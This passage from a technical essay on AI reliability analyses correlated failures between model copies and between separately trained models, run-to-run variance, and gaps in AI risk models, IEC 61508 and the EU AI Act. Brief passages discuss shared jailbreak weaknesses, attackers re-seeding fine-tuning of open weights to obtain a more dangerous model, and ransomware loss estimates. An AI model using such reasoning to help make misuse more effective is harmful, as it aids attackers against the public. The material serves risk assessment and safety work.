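for n components that must all fail. (They write X for the failure rate.) For the mixed recipe, the ratio is 9.8 for two copies and 97 for three. The shape of the distribution also matters. By their formulas, a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median has a ratio of 7.1 for two components and 357 for three. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance also has a ratio of 7.1 for two, but only 94 for three. Someone who knows just the mean and variance of θ can therefore calculate the risk for two copies but not for three.

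Testing the model lowers the risk of a double failure, but it can make the shortcut of squaring the mean even less accurate. After 500 clean tests of a model from the mixed recipe, the probability of a double failure, E[θ²], falls from 10 in a million to 0.07 in a million. The squared mean falls proportionally more, to 0.0003 in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 245. Nearly all the remaining risk of a double failure comes from the small chance that the model is bad, in which case both copies are bad. The factor returns to 1 only when further tests have practically ruled out a bad model.

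Wilson and Hunt (2000), in *Problems with correlated data*, argue that the usual treatment of components with shared data is too conservative. They say that treating the data as uncorrelated is more realistic and still overestimates how often the group fails. This is plausible for valves. Two valves of the same type may have had different wear and maintenance, so their true failure rates can differ even when both estimates come from the same records. Drawing a single rate for both ignores that difference.

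That objection does not apply to copies of one AI model, because they have the same weights and therefore exactly the same θ under the same operating profile and settings. Wilson and Hunt's position is much closer to the truth for two models from separate training runs. If the developer knows the recipe's share of bad runs, the two models' failure rates are independent, and squaring the mean failure rate gives the correct probability of a double failure on unrelated inputs. If the developer thinks the share is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, the failure rates are somewhat correlated, because a high share would affect both runs. The probability of a double failure is then about 1.25 times the squared mean, compared with 9.8 times for two copies of one model.

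### Copies that read the same input

Two copies can also fail together when everyone knows θ exactly. The pharmacy's first model, with θ = 0.00036, failed only on 2 percent of its notes, with probability 0.018 on each. If two copies of it read the same note and sample their answers separately, both fail with probability

0.02 × 0.018² ≈ 0.0000065.

Squaring θ would give 0.00000013, which is 50 times too low. The copies fail together because they have trouble with the same notes.

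Reactor engineers would call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several components at once. Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to distinguish it from the state-of-knowledge correlation and include both, because including one does not cover the other. Better knowledge of θ removes the state-of-knowledge correlation, but the common cause remains as long as the copies share weights and inputs.

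At temperature zero, with repeatable arithmetic, the second copy adds no protection at all. Both copies give the same answer to the same note, so the probability that both fail is just the failure rate of one. For an untested model from the mixed recipe, the figures are:

| Arrangement | Probability that both fail, per million |
|---|---|
| Two separately trained models, unrelated inputs | 1.0 |
| Two copies of one model, unrelated inputs | 10 |
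| Two copies of one model, same input, temperature zero | 1,009 |

### Would separately trained models fail together?

The obvious remedy is to train the second model separately. How much this helps when both models read the same note depends on whether they find the same notes hard. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for programs written by separate teams, and their result carries over to training runs. As before, let s(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen run fails on input x. Two separate runs both fail on that input with probability s(x)², so over all inputs the probability that both fail is

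Σ P(x) · s(x)² = (E[θ])² + Var[s(x)].

The last term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, models from independent runs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Half of the models trained with the earlier recipe misread decimal points, and the other half misread abbreviated drug names. Each of these appears in 1 percent of notes, so every model fails on 1 percent of notes. Two separately trained models both fail on the same note with probability 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.5 percent, which is 50 times the result of squaring the 1 percent failure rate. Adding the second model only halves the risk, because half the time it has the same weakness as the first.

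Voting among three models can increase the risk on the hardest inputs. If each run misreads a certain abbreviation with probability s, at least two of three runs misread it with probability 3s² − 2s³. This is lower than s when s is below one half and higher when s is above it. If 80 percent of runs misread an abbreviation, a majority of three would misread it about 90 percent of the time.

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions from different development processes. Let s(A, x) and s(B, x) be the chances that models from recipes A and B fail on input x. The probability that one model from each recipe fails on the same input is

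E[θ(A)] · E[θ(B)] + Cov[s(A, x), s(B, x)].

The covariance is positive if models from the two recipes tend to fail on the same inputs, but it can be negative if they tend to fail on different ones. When it is negative, both models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose every model from recipe A misreads decimal points and every model from recipe B misreads abbreviations. Each model still fails on 1 percent of notes, but the two never fail on the same note.

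### Shared errors between today's models

For multiple-choice questions, the evidence mostly points to a positive covariance, even between models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. If 15 models failed independently and each was right only 70 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 95 percent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

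*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. In one set of test results, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Faulty answer keys could partly explain this, since two good models that agree on the true answer would both be marked wrong. If the effect is real, a hospital that chooses the two most accurate models may get less protection from the second one than their separate scores suggest.

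Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had a mean correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into training made little difference. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts with errors of equal size would reduce the error variance by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent for independent errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters err in the same direction when an event surprises everyone, whatever their training. But the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which suggests that surprise alone does not explain the models' higher correlation.

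Raw agreement on wrong answers can also exaggerate how much two particular models have in common, because some questions have one especially common wrong answer. To help with this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples several answers from each model and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. Its measure is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong and identical, among pairs with at least one wrong answer. If both answers are right in 10 of 25 pairs, and wrong and identical in 6, the measure is 6/15, or 0.4. The paper compares this with a baseline that uses other models to estimate how often wrong answers to the same question coincide.

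These studies compare different companies' models, not repeated runs of the same training recipe. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment is closer to the pharmacy's situation. Models pretrained separately on the same data shared only slightly more weaknesses than models trained on different data, so changing the data as well as the seed may add little protection. Rare dosing errors could follow a different pattern from those common failures.

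A developer who wants to rely on two models should therefore measure their joint failures directly, by giving both the same notes and counting how often both are wrong. Joint failures are usually rarer than either model's individual failures, so measuring their rate takes even more notes than measuring one model's θ.

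## Do published AI risk models and safety standards make this separation?

Three recent AI risk models have no separate term for the training run, although at least one has an obvious place for it. The field is young, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best current methods. The paper also points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it.

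Risk methods outside AI also leave uncertainty out. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, reviewed about 370 publications and concluded that many established methods treat uncertainty only implicitly or reduce it to a single probability. Their examples suggest why uncertainty from the training run is easy to misclassify. They list differences in component lifetime as aleatory and the unknown failure rate of a new technology as epistemic. The spread between sister runs resembles differences in component lifetime, but uncertainty about the deployed model's θ is epistemic because θ is an unknown failure rate of a new technology.

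### Likelihood bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the nuclear industry's risk assessment method into a workbook. Assessors write scenarios in which an AI system causes harm, then give each one a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The top likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. The bands are broad partly so that assessors don't have to attach an uncertainty figure to every estimate. Assessors therefore have no separate range for uncertainty about which model training produced, and can only include it in the likelihood.

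Wisakanto and colleagues show how an assessor might break that likelihood down:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused).

For a deployed model, the first factor is about a fixed property of the weights, while the other two are about events that can happen again and again. The difference matters when an assessor converts an estimate from one time frame to another. Suppose 5 percent of training runs produce the capability, and a model that has it causes harm with probability 0.5 each year. The one-year probability is 2.5 percent, and the five-year probability is

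0.05 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 4.8 percent.

An assessor who treats the 2.5 percent as an independent chance each year gets 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 11.9 percent, over five years, which wrongly moves the scenario into the top band. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider dependencies between steps and how often opportunities arise, so a careful assessor could avoid this error.

They also compare modern AI to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation, and mention fine-tuning and new releases among the causes. This comparison doesn't separate changes to the weights, which are a new draw from the randomness of training, from changes to the prompt or tools, which leave the weights as they were. The workbook's report card records the system's version, so a reader can at least tell which release the estimates are for.

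### SaferAI's cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by SaferAI, presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. These quantities form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the ones feeding into it.

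The network's top inputs are AI scores on two tests, Cybench (40 hacking-competition problems) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change with the hardest task an AI could complete. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

An analyst can fix the test score or give it a distribution. Murray and colleagues suggest using a distribution to represent uncertainty about a model's capabilities or a mix of several models. That distribution could include variation between sister runs. The published results, however, use fixed scores, and the range around each result represents the experts' uncertainty.

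The scores for "state of the art" AI come from different models. The Cybench score of 55 percent is from Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the BountyBench score of 12.5 percent is from an OpenAI coding agent. Combining them is reasonable when modeling criminals who can pick the best tool for each job, but the resulting estimate does not describe any single set of weights.

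Estimating a distribution over sister runs would require repeated attempts at each task, because the score in the network refers to a single attempt. Suppose a model solves ten of BountyBench's 40 tasks half the time and never solves the others. Its single-attempt score averages 12.5 percent, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points from sampling randomness alone, so identical sister runs could get different scores.

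*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk modellers may need expert judgement where historical data are sparse, and that the limits of such judgement for frontier AI remain underexplored. To estimate a term for variation between training runs, a developer could collect data instead, at least for smaller models or for fine-tuning.

### Putting a run-to-run term into a published estimate

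One of the nine scenarios is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues work out its baseline, without useful AI, by simple multiplication:

10 criminal groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Training randomness can't affect this figure because no trained model is involved. So suppose the criminals get hold of a model from a new recipe. In nine runs out of ten, the recipe produces a model that is no help to them. In the tenth, it produces one that doubles all four factors, which multiplies the expected loss by 16, to about $1.64 billion. (These effects are invented; only the baseline and the structure come from the report.) Before anyone tests the model, the expected loss is

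0.9 × $102 million + 0.1 × $1,638 million ≈ $256 million.

To get this answer from a simulation, the analyst has to draw the training run once per pass and let it set all four factors. The network has two test scores at the top. The damage is linked to Cybench, and the numbers of attackers and attempts are linked to BountyBench. Assume that the higher chance of success also comes from the steps linked to BountyBench. An analyst could easily give each score its own independent distribution instead. The simulation would then often pair a dangerous BountyBench score with a harmless Cybench one, although both scores come from the same weights.

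| How the simulation draws the training run | Expected annual loss | Probability that the model's expected loss exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each of the four factors | $150 million | 0.01% |
| Separately for each test score | $191 million | 1% |
| Once, for the whole network | $256 million | 10% |

The mean changes by less than a factor of two, but the chance of a very bad model changes a thousandfold. Nuclear guidance handles this effect by using one failure rate for a whole group of similar valves. Adding a node for the training run above both test scores would handle it here. Murray and colleagues already do something similar for their experts by taking every factor in a given pass from the same person, so that someone who guesses high does so throughout.

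Their main output is a distribution for expected annual harm, and they acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds some amount. The last column of the table suggests that the run-to-run term would matter most for such a probability.

After thorough testing of the model, the analyst can fix both scores again, and the estimate becomes either $102 million or $1.64 billion. Some doubt would remain in practice, because two models with the same scores may still differ in how much they help an attacker.

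### Release conditions and attackers who retrain

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simpler calculation to compare companies' safety thresholds. For each type of attack, the expected harm is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the yearly number of attempts, P the probability of success and h the harm per success. They subtract the harm expected without AI, then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public interface, less for restricted access and possibly more for open weights, which anyone can download. Their evidence of capability comes from tests of AI agents on a 32-step attack on a corporate network. They set the parameter values themselves, for illustration.

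This calculation does not include the training run. Anterola and colleagues also state that they ignore correlation between the stages of an attack, and a shared model would be one cause of it.

Open weights raise a further problem, because an attacker can fine-tune the model repeatedly and keep the most dangerous result. Anterola and colleagues give the ability to fine-tune the model as one reason for a factor above 1. If one fine-tuning run in ten gives an especially dangerous model, an attacker who tries 20 seeds has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one. The mean over training runs may therefore be far too optimistic for misuse of open weights.

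### Are other uncertainties larger?

A risk modeller could argue for leaving out the training run because other unknowns are much bigger. For misuse, that is often plausible. In the ransomware scenario with state-of-the-art AI, the simulated experts' 5th and 95th percentiles for the number of criminal groups are about 4 and 58, a sixteenfold range. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk by far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

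By comparison, the run-to-run spread in failure rates in the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues was about a fifteenth of the mean. If both quantities are lognormal and independent, including a spread that small leaves the sixteenfold range practically unchanged. The run-to-run spread would have to be much larger to matter. For example, if the middle 90 percent of runs covered a tenfold range, the combined range would grow to about 36-fold.

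Platte and colleagues found something similar in the mine they studied. When they tested their old models on recordings made 34 months later, precision varied by about 0.08 either way depending on which locations they included, several times the spread between repeated runs.

The defence is much weaker when someone has to choose between two models, such as a developer deciding whether to replace a model with a retrained one. The criminals are the same either way, so the uncertainty about their number cancels out of the comparison. In the ransomware example, the bad model is 16 times worse than a good one whether there are 4 groups or 58. The developer can also test the model, which is usually easier than counting criminals. And in the pharmacy example, where the worry is ordinary error, there may be no attackers, and so no uncertainty about their number to outweigh the uncertainty about θ.

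### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) examined how confident a reader should be in a safety case for the claim that a model cannot help with harmful cyberattacks. They found that confidence hard to quantify, and they propose having a panel of simulated experts assign probabilities to the argument's lowest-level claims.

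Such a probability is a degree of belief about a particular model, so uncertainty about the training run belongs inside it.

If the developer tested a snapshot from before the end of training, the argument also depends on the claim that the rest of training did not add the ability. That claim can be true for one seed and false for another. In Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning experiment, significant misalignment appeared much earlier in one run than in the other. A reader who is 95 percent confident in the snapshot's test result and 90 percent confident that it carries over to the release should be between 85 and 90 percent confident that both hold, depending on how the two doubts are related.

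### Random and systematic failures in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, divides failures into two classes. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a relay wearing out, and happen at unpredictable times. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause, such as a design mistake, and recur whenever the same conditions do. Removing one requires changing what produced it, such as the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. Software does not wear out, so software faults belong to the systematic class.

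Engineers calculate the probability of dangerous random hardware failures and compare it with a target. For systematic failures, they mostly rely on prescribed development and checking methods, which are stricter for more critical functions.

By these definitions, a fault from a bad training run is systematic, even if the random seed caused it, because every copy of the model has it and the same input can trigger it again. A safety engineer who followed the standard would therefore leave it out of the hardware failure probability, and so would not treat it as chance at each use.

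The fit is awkward in other ways, though. Strict development methods work by preventing and catching mistakes, but the mixed recipe produces a bad model one time in ten even if nobody makes a mistake. The developer can also remove the fault by running the same recipe with another seed, which is an unusual kind of design change. Careful development is therefore not enough for a trained model, and somebody has to test the particular weights that the training run produced.

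Platte and colleagues point out a gap in a more specialised standard, ISO/IEC 18305, which covers testing of indoor localisation systems. It does not address how to assess a learned model across devices, staff and years of operation. They turn instead to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which requires a quantitative statement of uncertainty for every measurement, and they use the spread between repeated trainings to provide it. That spread is better suited to describing a training recipe than a single deployed model.

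### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk-management process throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. Providers must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. They may test at any point in development, but must do so before the system goes on the market or into service. A limit on θ would be a natural threshold, and a provider could show that its deployed model meets it without knowing about sister runs.

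Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers have to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. If a system continues to learn in service, they also have to guard against biased outputs feeding back into later training.

Neither article mentions repeated training runs, requires the final test to use the exact weights the provider releases, or covers replacing a model with one from another run of the same recipe. Elsewhere, the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but it isn't obvious that retraining with a new seed would count as one if the data, code and intended purpose stayed the same.

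The accuracy declaration gives little protection here, because a provider could swap in a model from a sister run that matches the declared figure but makes more of the dangerous errors.
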